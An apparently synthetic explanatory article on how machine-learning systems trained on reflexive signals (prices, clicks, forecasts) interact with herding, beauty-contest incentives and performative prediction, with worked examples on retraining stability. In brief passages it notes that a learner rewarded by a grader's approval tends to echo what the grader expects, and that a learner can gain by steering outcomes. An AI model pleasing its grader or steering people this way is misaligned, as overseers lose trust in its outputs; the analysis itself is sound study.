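# Training learning systems on reward signals produced by other agents' beliefs

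## When does a reward depend on what other agents believe?

A machine-learning system, or learner, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them little by little so that the learner's output gets a higher reward or a lower loss (a penalty for error). In supervised learning, each training example comes with an answer, called a label, such as "spam" for an email or the sale price for a house, and the learner is penalized for missing it. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and then receives a reward, such as points in a game or the profit on a trade.

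The standard theory assumes that a model's predictions cannot affect the process that generates the data, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in *Performative Prediction* (2023). That assumption fits rainfall, but it fits prices, popularity, engagement and citation counts poorly, because people and algorithms produce them while watching and trying to anticipate one another. Such a signal is reflexive, meaning that its value depends partly on what other agents believe, predict or do in response to one another. A learner trained on a reflexive signal can score well by being right about the world or about the other agents, and the score alone does not show which.

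### Whose beliefs get into the signal

Whether a program passes a test suite depends on beliefs only through the tests, which reflect some programmer's idea of correct behaviour. Once the tests are written, other programmers can't make a failing program pass by agreeing that it is correct. Whether it rains tomorrow doesn't depend on anyone's opinion at all.

A share price is the price at which a buyer and a seller last agreed to trade, and traders' beliefs affect it through the orders they place. An investor who plans to hold the shares for twenty years cares mostly about what the company will earn, while one who plans to sell on Friday cares what other traders will pay that day, and both investors' orders affect the price.

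A song's play count initially reflects listeners' tastes, but people tend to try songs that are already popular and streaming services tend to promote them, so the later count also reflects early listeners' choices and a ranking algorithm's forecasts. Click rates (clicks divided by the number of times an item appeared) reflect what users expect from a headline or picture, because they click before reading or watching. Click rates also depend on the platform's predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a recommender that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

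Citation counts depend on the beliefs of other researchers. An author may cite a paper because it was useful, because reviewers will expect to see it, or because everybody else cited it and so the author had heard of it. House prices also depend on beliefs, though less obviously. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of Zillow, a property site that publishes automated estimates of what homes are worth. Those estimates set buyers' and sellers' expectations, which affect the sale price, and the sale price is the natural label for training the next estimating model.

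Other agents' beliefs can change an outcome or only the record of it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* illustrates the difference with a teacher who expects a pupil to do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or may only mark the pupil's essays more kindly. Predictive policing can also change the record alone. Software forecasts a crime hotspot, the police send extra patrols, and the patrols record more crime there, whether or not more crime took place. A learner usually sees only the record, so it can't tell from its training data whether the outcome itself changed.

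### Matching, anticipation and crowding

Rewards can depend on other agents in three ways, which call for different remedies and which people often run together.

A *matching* reward is a reward for agreeing with what others believe now. Examples include training a model to reproduce today's betting odds or to give the answer that most other models give. If the others know a lot, this takes little effort and often teaches the learner well. If they share a mistake, the learner is rewarded for reproducing it and penalized for correcting it.

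An *anticipation* reward depends on how well the learner predicts what others will later believe or do. Examples include short-term trading profit and a bonus for picking songs that will chart next month. This kind of reward is more likely than a matching reward to favor true beliefs. If a company is due to publish its earnings on Thursday, a good guess at Thursday's share price requires a good guess at the earnings, so the learner gains by finding out first what everyone will soon know. But if the others will stay wrong until after the learner has collected its reward, the reward favors predicting their mistaken beliefs over finding the truth.

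A *crowding* reward falls as more agents choose the same thing. A quiet road stops being quiet when every navigation app recommends it. Suppose a share sells for 90, six buyers correctly believe it is worth 100, and each purchase raises the price by 2, an effect traders call price impact. The first buyer stands to gain 10, the second 8, the fifth 2, and the sixth nothing, because the price has reached 100.

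One activity can combine these dependencies. A trader's profit depends on anticipating other traders and shrinks as more of them take the same position. Agents rewarded for matching or anticipating others can also have good reason to copy them. In the extreme, this produces an information cascade, in which each agent in turn ignores its own evidence and follows those before it.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

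The learner's own predictions may be among the beliefs that affect the reward signal. Sociologists and economists use the word *performativity* for the causal effect of a prediction or model on the thing it predicts or describes. In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service sold business forecasts based on three curves, and the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote a book in 1928 arguing that the enterprise could not succeed. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes his central claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Holmes plans to ride the train to Dover, Moriarty foresees this and plans to wait there, Holmes foresees that and decides to get off early, and Moriarty foresees that too. Morgenstern thought that adding more people only made the problem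 worse.

But a false forecast or belief about a situation can also prompt behaviour that makes it true. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using the parable of a bank run. A sound bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash. A rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it cannot pay them all at once. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, notes that the bank was fictitious. Merton's main application was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of the unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with little work except strikebreaking.

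The investor George Soros applied a similar idea to finance and called it reflexivity, most fully in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He argued that prices change the facts they are supposed to reflect. In the American conglomerate boom of the 1960s, companies with highly priced shares used those shares to buy cheaper companies. This raised their earnings per share, which for a time seemed to justify the high price.

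Morgenstern and Merton described the same relationship between prediction and outcome, but with opposite signs. Under *positive feedback* a higher prediction raises the outcome, as in the bank run. Under *negative feedback* a higher prediction lowers it, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains the sign with two kinds of people: "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Many settings contain both kinds. Opinion polls can draw voters towards the leading party or the trailing one, and Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the first shift to mental shortcuts and the second to concerns about fairness.

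### A public forecast can still come true

In 1954, three economists answered Morgenstern mathematically. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, studied election forecasts. They distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them.

Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, such as a vote share. Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome after people have heard it and reacted. The forecast is correct when R(ŷ) = ŷ. At least one correct forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome. This is because the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0, where no outcome is lower than the forecast, or positive at ŷ = 1, where no outcome is higher. Since the gap is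 also continuous, it must equal zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many forecasts at once.

Morgenstern's intuition fails, or at least does not apply, when the response to a forecast is continuous. Suppose every driver takes a certain road if the forecast share of drivers on it is below one half, and avoids it otherwise. A forecast below one half fills the road and any other forecast empties it, so no forecast is right, as with Holmes and Moriarty. If thousands of drivers have different thresholds, the share taking the road instead falls gradually as the forecast rises, and at some point the two must match.

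Suppose a local paper forecasts that a share ŷ of a town will attend a festival, and the share that actually attends is R(ŷ) = 0.2 + 0.6ŷ. A fifth of the town goes even if the paper predicts that nobody will, and each extra ten points in the forecast raises attendance by six points. The forecast is self-consistent when ŷ = 0.2 + 0.6ŷ, which gives ŷ = 0.5. If the paper prints 0.5, half the town comes. If it prints 0.2, attendance is 0.32. If it then prints the previous year's attendance each year, attendance rises to 0.392 and then 0.435, approaching 0.5.

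Attendance in this example also changes by more than underlying interest does. If interest rises by four points, so that R(ŷ) = 0.24 + 0.6ŷ, the self-consistent forecast rises by ten points, to 0.6. A learner that treated attendance as a plain measure of interest would overstate the change by a factor of two and a half, even if every attendance figure were right. With negative feedback, such as R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ, the correct forecast is again 0.5, but successive forecasts alternate above and below it as they approach it: printing 0.2 produces 0.68, printing 0.68 produces 0.392, and printing 0.392 produces 0.565. The theory of performative prediction addresses whether such sequences settle when the forecaster is a model repeatedly refitted to the data its own use produces.

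Both lines cross the diagonal once, but an S-shaped response can cross it several times. Take a messaging app that people join only if they expect enough others to join. Suppose R stays at 0.1 for forecasts up to 0.3, rises in a straight line to 0.9 at a forecast of 0.7, and stays at 0.9 from there on. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are then all exactly correct once published. The forecast of 0.5 is unstable, because if each outcome is published as the next forecast, a small initial error grows. Starting at 0.55 gives outcomes of 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.9, while starting at 0.45 leads down to 0.1. Multiple correct forecasts require positive feedback strong enough that, somewhere along the curve, a one-point rise in the forecast raises the outcome by more than one point. If a higher forecast always lowers the outcome, a continuous response has exactly one correct forecast.

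When forecasts influence outcomes, a perfect record does not show that a forecaster predicted the only possible outcome. A forecaster who announces 0.9 and one who announces 0.1 are equally accurate, though each has helped bring about a different outcome. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* mainly objects that this kind of accuracy hides mistakes and deflects scrutiny, because people rarely investigate a prediction that came true.

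The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera observes that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. In a richer model, of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless predictions draw on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

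### How traders made option prices fit a formula

The best-studied case of performativity in a real market concerns options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price by a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what a call option should cost, given the share price, the set price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price swings). The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year.

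*An Equation And Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that the option-pricing formula at first fitted prices in the old informal New York market only approximately, and prices on the new Chicago exchange less well. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies in Chicago had become too small to matter economically, partly because traders had begun to use the formula. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices. Traders compared these with market prices, sold options that looked overpriced and bought options on the same share that looked underpriced, which pushed both prices towards those on the sheets. The formula also helped to make its own assumptions true. It assumed that traders could borrow freely to buy shares. American rules forbade this, but regulators later exempted options dealers whose shareholdings stayed close to the amounts the formula prescribed.

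MacKenzie and Millo (2003) conclude in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that option theory succeeded because markets changed to fit it, not because it had uncovered existing price patterns. In Brisset's summary of the argument, traders used the model to anticipate option prices. Robert C. Merton, who worked on the theory with Black and Scholes, made the general point that "reality will eventually imitate theory".

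On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell so far that, under the formula's assumptions about price movements, the odds against that day's fall in index futures were about 10¹⁶⁰ to one. Option prices then moved away from the formula and stayed away. MacKenzie cites this in reply to the suggestion that the formula was simply correct and traders took a few years to learn it. It counts heavily against that explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier convergence came from the price sheets, since trading costs were falling over the same years. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, gives the formula a smaller role, arguing that it formalised and refined what option traders were already doing and that the new exchanges directly caused the boom in trading.

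The Black–Scholes formula was close enough to workable that traders made it accurate by using it. A formula that doubled every option's value would have cost buyers money month after month until they dropped it. A learner fitted to Chicago prices in 1979 would have recovered something very like the Black–Scholes formula, but it would have been learning in part what was printed on Black's sheets.

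## When does it pay to follow others instead of one's own evidence?

A Chicago options trader in the 1970s could have priced from Black's sheets because the formula might value options better than the trader's own judgement, or because other traders might soon use the same sheets, whether or not the prices were right. Economists have a standard model for each motive. In the beauty contest, agents follow others because they gain by making similar choices. In an information cascade, agents gain only by being right, and they follow others who may know something they don't.

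### The beauty contest

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the British economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. Each entrant therefore has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Picking one's own favourites is a poor strategy, and so is picking the faces most people find prettiest, because the other entrants are also trying to predict each other's picks.

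Investors who plan to sell soon have the same problem. Keynes pointed out that if you think a share is worth 30 but expect the market to value it at 20 in three months, it makes no sense to buy it at 25. He accepted that some investors still buy for the long run, but thought the odds were against them. They need more money to ignore short-term price swings, and the boards and committees that manage investment funds find them rash. Keynes wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

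Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned the contest into a model with an exact solution. Many agents each choose a number a without knowing the true number θ. An agent loses (1 − r)(a − θ)² for its distance from the truth, plus r times the average squared distance between its number and everybody else's. The constant r, between 0 and 1, sets how much matching others matters. A further term makes the matching part zero-sum, so the population benefits only from getting close to θ.

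Every agent sees a public signal y, which equals θ plus an error common to all agents, and a private signal x, which equals θ plus an error specific to that agent. The public signal has precision α and the private signal has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error.

An agent that cared only about the truth would weight its signals in proportion to their precision, which gives the public one a weight of α/(α + β). For an agent that also wants to match, the best choice is

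a = (1 − r)E[θ] + rE[ā],

where ā is the average choice and E[·] is the agent's best estimate given its two signals. Suppose everybody else puts weight k on the private signal and 1 − k on the public one. Private errors cancel across a large population, so ā = kθ + (1 − k)y. Substituting this gives

a = (1 − r + rk)E[θ] + r(1 − k)y.

The private signal enters only through E[θ], where its weight is β/(α + β), so its total weight is (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β). In equilibrium all agents use the same weight, so this must equal k. Solving for k gives β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), and the public signal gets the rest:

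1 − k = α/(α + β(1 − r)).

The wish to match therefore changes the weights exactly as if private evidence had become less precise, falling from β to β(1 − r).

If both precisions are 1 and r is 0.8, the weight on the public signal is 1/1.2, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 when r is zero. The squared error that all agents share is the square of this weight divided by α, so it rises from 0.25 to 0.69. The part from private errors falls from 0.25 to 0.03. Total error rises from 0.50 to 0.72 even though the agents disagree with one another much less, so in this example closer agreement accompanies lower accuracy.

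Even a rational agent is pulled towards the public signal when it reasons about other agents' reasoning. Suppose the public signal is 10 and one agent's private signal is 14. Its best estimate of θ is 12. The others saw the same 10, and their private signals average out at θ, so it expects their average estimate to be halfway between 10 and 12, at 11. It expects their average estimate of the average estimate to be 10.5, and each further round of this reasoning gives a number closer to 10. The agent ends up choosing 10.67.

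A learner can reach the same weights without reasoning about other agents. Least-squares training pushes a model's output towards the expected value of its label. If the label is one-fifth truth and four-fifths the average output of similar models, training produces the best choice in the formula above. If the models start by weighting the two signals equally and are all retrained repeatedly on such labels, the weight on the public signal rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.78 and 0.81, and approaches 0.83.

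The damage is worse for anyone who uses the average choice as a measurement, as when an average rating becomes a training label. Morris and Shin note that such a user would want agents to rely almost entirely on their private signals, because the errors in those signals cancel in the average. With a hundred agents and equal precisions, the ideal weight on the public signal is 1/101, which gives the average a squared error of about 0.01. At r = 0.8, the squared error is 0.69. They add that this comparison depends on the private errors being independent, which is often unrealistic.

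Under crowding rewards, where Morris and Shin replace the incentive to match others with an incentive to differ, agents instead overweight their private signals. If the best choice is E[θ] − 0.8E[ā] and the precisions are equal, the private signal gets 64% of the total weight instead of half. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, extend the analysis to a broader class of economies and find that a motive to match makes actions more sensitive to public information and the aggregate more volatile.

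### Can better public information do harm?

Morris and Shin concluded that more precise public information can leave people further from the truth, which worried central bankers. If β stays at 1 and r at 0.8, agents with no public signal rely on private evidence, and their mean squared error is 1. Adding a poor public signal, with a precision of 0.12, raises the error to 1.56, because agents rely on it to stay close to one another. Increasing the precision further reduces the error, to 1 at a precision of 0.6 and to the 0.72 found above at a precision of 1.

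Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the algebra but thought it favoured openness. Extra public precision does harm only if r is above one half and the public signal's precision is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r) times the private signal's, a multiple that never exceeds 1/8. Central banks put far more resources into economic data than any private agent does, so Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that their information was eight times as noisy. He also showed that a public signal as precise as the private one is always better than no public signal.

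Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both points in a reply under the same title. They observed that the precision above which publishing beats silence, β(2r − 1), is close to β when r is close to 1. They also raised a case the original formula omits, in which a mistaken conventional wisdom has affected everyone's private evidence. A central bank has one source with the same flaw and one clean source, and can publish either a pooled estimate or the clean source alone. With r at 0.5, as in their example, and two equally noisy sources, pooling halves the variance of the public error from 1 to 0.5 but raises the agents' mean squared error from 0.35 to 0.39. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the bank's flawed source is an average of the private signals, in which case pooling lowers the agents' error to 0.20. Whether pooling helps therefore depends on whose errors overlap and by how much.

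The answer also depends on the rest of the economy. Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, found that the beauty-contest lessons did not carry over to their business-cycle model. But Svensson's objection doesn't change the weights agents give their signals. Agents that want to match one another still overuse the public signal at any r between 0 and 1, but he argues that a reasonably good public signal is worth having anyway.

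### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that, before any tips, A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels their own, so they rely on the 51% and also choose A. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after them. All hundred eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

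If the second person had followed their own tip and gone to B, the third would have known of two tips for B and one for A, and everyone after would have gone to B too. The second person loses nothing by ignoring their tip, but doing so harms later choosers. Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a symmetrical version in which the error rate can be calculated. People decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. They see all earlier decisions but not the private signals behind them. In this example, each private signal is right two times in three, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

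The first person follows their signal. Say it is favourable and they adopt.

The second person can infer that the first person's signal was favourable. If their own is favourable too, they adopt. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and they flip a coin. Suppose they adopt.

The third person sees two adoptions but doesn't know whether the second came from a favourable signal or a coin toss. If the thing is good, the second person adopts with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, so the chance of two adoptions is 2/3 × 5/6 = 10/18. If it is bad, the chance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/18. Two adoptions favour "good" by 2.5 to 1. An unfavourable signal halves the odds to 1.25 to 1, which still favours adopting, so the third person adopts whatever their signal. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice and so faces the same odds and also adopts, as does everyone after.

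If the first two people had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled and the third would have been in the same position as the first. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He et al., 2025) states the general rule: people ignore their own signal once the public belief in one option exceeds the probability that their signal is right. After two adoptions, the public belief in "good" is 71%, while a signal is right only 67% of the time.

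The first two people start a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. Otherwise the process begins again with the next two. The share of cascades that are wrong is 2/9 divided by 7/9, which is 2/7, or about 29%. A queue of any length therefore does barely better than one person deciding alone, who is wrong 33% of the time. A majority vote among 101 people, each following their own signal, would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If people in the queue with balanced evidence always followed their own signal, the share of wrong cascades would fall to 20%.

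When people decide in turn and the first person's signal is slightly more reliable than the others', the second person defers to the first, and everyone ends up relying on a single signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first person's signal were slightly less reliable than the rest.

### Why cascades break easily

A cascade with a million followers may contain the evidence of only one or two people, so a little new evidence can break it. Suppose that, late in the cascade, someone publishes an unfavourable report that is right only 60% of the time, which makes it less reliable than any individual's signal. The odds that the popular choice is good fall from 2.5 to about 1.67. An unfavourable private signal would now lower them to 0.83, below even, so the next person has reason to use their own evidence again. Bikhchandani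 and colleagues contrast this with conformity that comes from sanctions or from a benefit to matching others, which gets harder to dislodge as more people join.

Occasional outside evidence therefore makes cascades much more likely to be correct. In their calculations with signals that are right three times in four, 81% of cascades are correct without public signals. Among a thousand choosers, the share rises to 86% with an average of one public signal and to 98% with ten. But a noisy public signal released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the earliest choices less informative.

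Cascades also depend on coarse choices. An amount that can vary continuously reveals more of the evidence behind a decision than a choice between "adopt" and "reject", which hides most of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct choice when actions can vary continuously. A price that moves with every purchase weakens cascades for a related reason. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), treats the complete blockage of learning as specific to cascades, since watching others can also pool information efficiently.

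A recommender that profits from adoption can encourage a cascade without lying. Arghal and colleagues model a recommender that controls how informative each person's signal is, and show that it sometimes gains by making signals vaguer. For example, if the public belief that adopting is the right choice is 60%, someone whose signal is right two times in three will still act on it, while someone whose signal is right only 55% of the time will adopt regardless of their signal. When language models played both the recommender and the customers, the recommender's strategy broadly followed the theory, with some deviations that suggested non-Bayesian reasoning.

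### What people do in the laboratory

In a 1997 experiment by Anderson and Holt, six people chose in turn, each with a signal that was right two times in three. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that participants whose signal went against the cascade followed the signal more than a quarter of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose signal agreed with the cascade went against both.

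Goeree and colleagues ran longer sequences, of 20 and 40 people, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. In theory, practically every sequence should fall into a cascade and stay there, but only 25 of 322 did. In all the others, cascades formed and then broke, often several times, and most reversals went from the wrong answer to the right one. In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade held a signal against it, so the break gave information to those who chose later. They explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when the expected loss is larger. In this model, every choice reveals a little about the chooser's signal, and beliefs eventually converge on the truth.

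People in these experiments seem to follow others less often than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of the experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, players earned 53% of the possible payoff, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly more than random choice would bring. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on that paper, dispute the payoff estimates behind these conclusions.

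If the 2-to-1 threshold is roughly right, it explains much of the fragility. When the third person in the example above gets an unfavourable signal, the odds favour following the others by only 1.25 to 1, so a typical player would stick with the signal and no cascade would start there. This costs the player money on average but helps everyone who chooses later. Training a learner hard on its own accuracy would probably push it to follow others as soon as the odds favoured doing so, so human experiments may understate how readily such learners would herd.

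Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the basic experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, to model proceedings in which people gain when their reports agree with others'. They observed substantial cascades.

### Which model fits a trained learner

The two kinds of herding can look identical from outside, but an agent that privately learns the truth will make the right choice in a cascade and not in the beauty contest. Suppose θ is 14 in the earlier case, with a public signal of 10, r = 0.8 and equal precisions. The other agents' choices average 10.67, so the best choice for the agent that knows θ is 11.33, and better evidence won't bring it to 14 while the reward stays the same.

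*Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) gives the example of teaching assistants marking exams for a professor. If each marks one question in turn and can see the marks for earlier questions, a cascade can develop, because an assistant may guess from those marks instead of working through the answer. If they mark separately but expect a reward for agreement, they may all give higher marks for neat handwriting, since each expects the others to. At least the first choice in a cascade reflects somebody's evidence, whereas a group rewarded for agreement can settle on a cue that carries no information.

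Hiding the other assistants' marks would prevent the cascade but not the handwriting problem. Banerjee suggests a similar remedy for his diners, who might all agree in advance that the first few should choose without seeing one another's choices. Later diners could then learn from several independent choices. In Morris and Shin's model, agents never see one another's choices, but they still herd on the public signal.

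Which model applies to a learner depends on what its label or reward contains, not on whether it can see what others are doing. A forecaster trained on whether it rained, with other forecasts among its inputs, fits the cascade model. It may be right to copy those forecasts, but doing so misleads anyone who later counts its forecast as independent evidence. A learner trained to reproduce the majority answer fits the beauty contest model with r close to 1. A learner rewarded for short-term trading profit falls between the two.

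Rewards from a judge who cannot check the answer create a different incentive. Banerjee distinguishes his model from Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, in which agents gain by convincing a principal that they are right, and a manager may copy an earlier manager to look competent. A learner rewarded with a grader's approval has much the same incentive as Keynes's fund managers, and will tend to give the answer the grader already expects.

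## Does repeated retraining settle down when models change the data they learn from?

In the herding models above, the agents' choices never changed what they were trying to find out. Restaurant B stayed better than A however many people ate at A. But a deployed model often changes the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model predicts that an applicant will probably default. The bank charges that applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains on its new loan records, it fits a model to borrowers whom the old model has already affected, and the new model will affect the next borrowers.

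When models change the data they learn from, repeated retraining can settle on one model, oscillate, or diverge. The outcome depends on how strongly the models change the data and, when there are several, on which models affect which models' data.

### One model and its own data

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt developed a formal theory of this problem, which they called performative prediction. The theory is built on a *distribution map*, which assigns to each setting θ of a model's parameters the distribution D(θ) of data that appears once the model is in use. (In Morris and Shin's contest, θ stood for an unknown truth instead.) Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

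The map has *sensitivity* ε if any two models whose parameters are a distance d apart produce distributions at most εd apart. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one into the other.

Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the data that result, fitting the best model to those data, deploying that model, and so on. Retraining doesn't change a *performatively stable* model, because it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

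Two properties of the loss also matter. Its curvature, γ, is the minimum rate at which the loss steepens as the parameters move away from their best values. Its smoothness constant, β, is the most that the slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is below γ/β, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less.

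Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss on the two sets of data differ by at most βεd. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so this difference can shift its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

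The festival forecasts described earlier are the simplest case. The model is a single number, and with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1. Attendance rose by six points for every extra ten points in the forecast, so the sensitivity is 0.6 and each round of retraining removes 40% of the remaining distance to the self-consistent forecast. If attendance had risen by eleven points instead, each round would have moved the forecast further from that value until it hit a limit.

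Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the three conditions (curvature, smoothness and low sensitivity) is missing. The road described earlier fills up when the forecast share of drivers is below one half and empties otherwise, so a model retrained on the previous day's traffic alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 forever. Abrupt responses like this are common when people act on a cutoff. For instance, schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, so a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a pupil gets help.

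Even when a stable model exists, it can be hard to find. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a recent proof that finding one is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1. Nobody knows a fast method for PPAD-hard problems, which include computing equilibria of general games.

### A stable model can be the worst one

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce. The two are the same in ordinary supervised learning, where the model doesn't affect the data, but under performativity a stable model can have the highest loss of any model once deployed.

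Suppose an online course shows every student the same estimate p of their chance of finishing, and seeing the estimate changes their true chance to 0.2 + 0.6p. The loss is the squared error, (1 − p)² for each student who finishes and p² for each who drops out. Repeated retraining leads to p = 0.5. Half the students then finish, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and its average loss is 0.25.

If the model predicted p = 1, 80% of students would get through and the average loss would be only 0.20, from the fifth who drop out. In general the deployed loss is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, the stable model. Farina and Perdomo note that earlier researchers had found other such cases, in which stable models maximize the deployed loss.

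Nothing in the course's records would reveal the problem. On data from the stable model, where half the students finish, p = 1 has a loss of 0.50, twice that of the stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Their way of splitting the deployed loss shows where the hidden gain comes from. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a candidate to replace it, then

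deployed loss of θ = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)].

The first term measures *learning*, or how well the candidate fits the world as it is, and the bracket measures *steering*, or how much the candidate gains by changing the world. For p = 1, the learning term is 0.50 and the steering term is −0.30.

Steering does not always benefit the people steered. Announcing p = 0 also gives a loss of 0.20, by discouraging all but a fifth of the students, although the other announcement gets four times as many through the course. Plain retraining doesn't search for either announcement, because it treats each batch of data as fixed. A learner that tries different models and keeps the one that scores best after deployment could find both, and some proposed reward rules aim to remove the incentive to steer.

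Medicine has more realistic examples. Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that predict whether a patient will die. Doctors who see a high predicted risk may withdraw life-saving treatment and move to supportive care, which can itself cause the death. The hospital's records then match the prediction, so retraining on them doesn't correct the model. A model that predicts readmission to hospital can have the opposite problem. If a high-risk warning prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well, the useful warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

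### Many models in one environment

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several learners whose models jointly affect the data. In a stable equilibrium, each model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner could lower its deployed loss by switching models, even counting the switch's effect on its own data. Narang and colleagues consider the Nash equilibrium more informative, but learners can find it efficiently only under stronger conditions.

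Their condition for retraining to converge to a stable equilibrium is that the square root of the sum of the squared ratios εβ/γ, with one ratio per learner, is below 1. Here ε measures how far that learner's data move when the whole set of models moves. If every ratio is 0.4, the condition is met with six learners, where the result is 0.98, but not with seven, where it is 1.06.

A single number leaves out who affects whom. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, keep that information in a table they call the reflexivity matrix, with one row and one column for each learner. The entry in row i and column j is

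Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ,

where aᵢⱼ is the most that the slope of learner i's loss can change when learner j's model moves by one unit, and μᵢ is the curvature of learner i's loss. By the same argument as for one learner, Γᵢⱼ limits how far j's deployment can move i's best response. The entries on the diagonal are the learners' effects on their own data.

Multiplying the matrix by a list of the learners' distances from equilibrium gives an upper limit on those distances after the next round of retraining. With repeated multiplication, the list eventually grows or shrinks by a steady factor, called the *spectral radius* of the matrix. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if this radius is below 1, the learners have exactly one stable equilibrium and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The total loss from being out of equilibrium also stays below a fixed limit, however long retraining continues.

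Suppose each learner's label rises by 0.15 for every unit rise in any other learner's forecast, and doesn't depend on that learner's own forecast. With k learners, the spectral radius is 0.15(k − 1). Seven learners give 0.90 and eight give 1.05, so adding one more identical learner crosses the threshold of 1. If all the forecasts start one unit too high, then after 20 rounds of retraining they are 0.12 too high with seven learners and 2.65 too high with eight. The original seven learners are the same in both cases, and a developer who tested one of them alone would have found no feedback.

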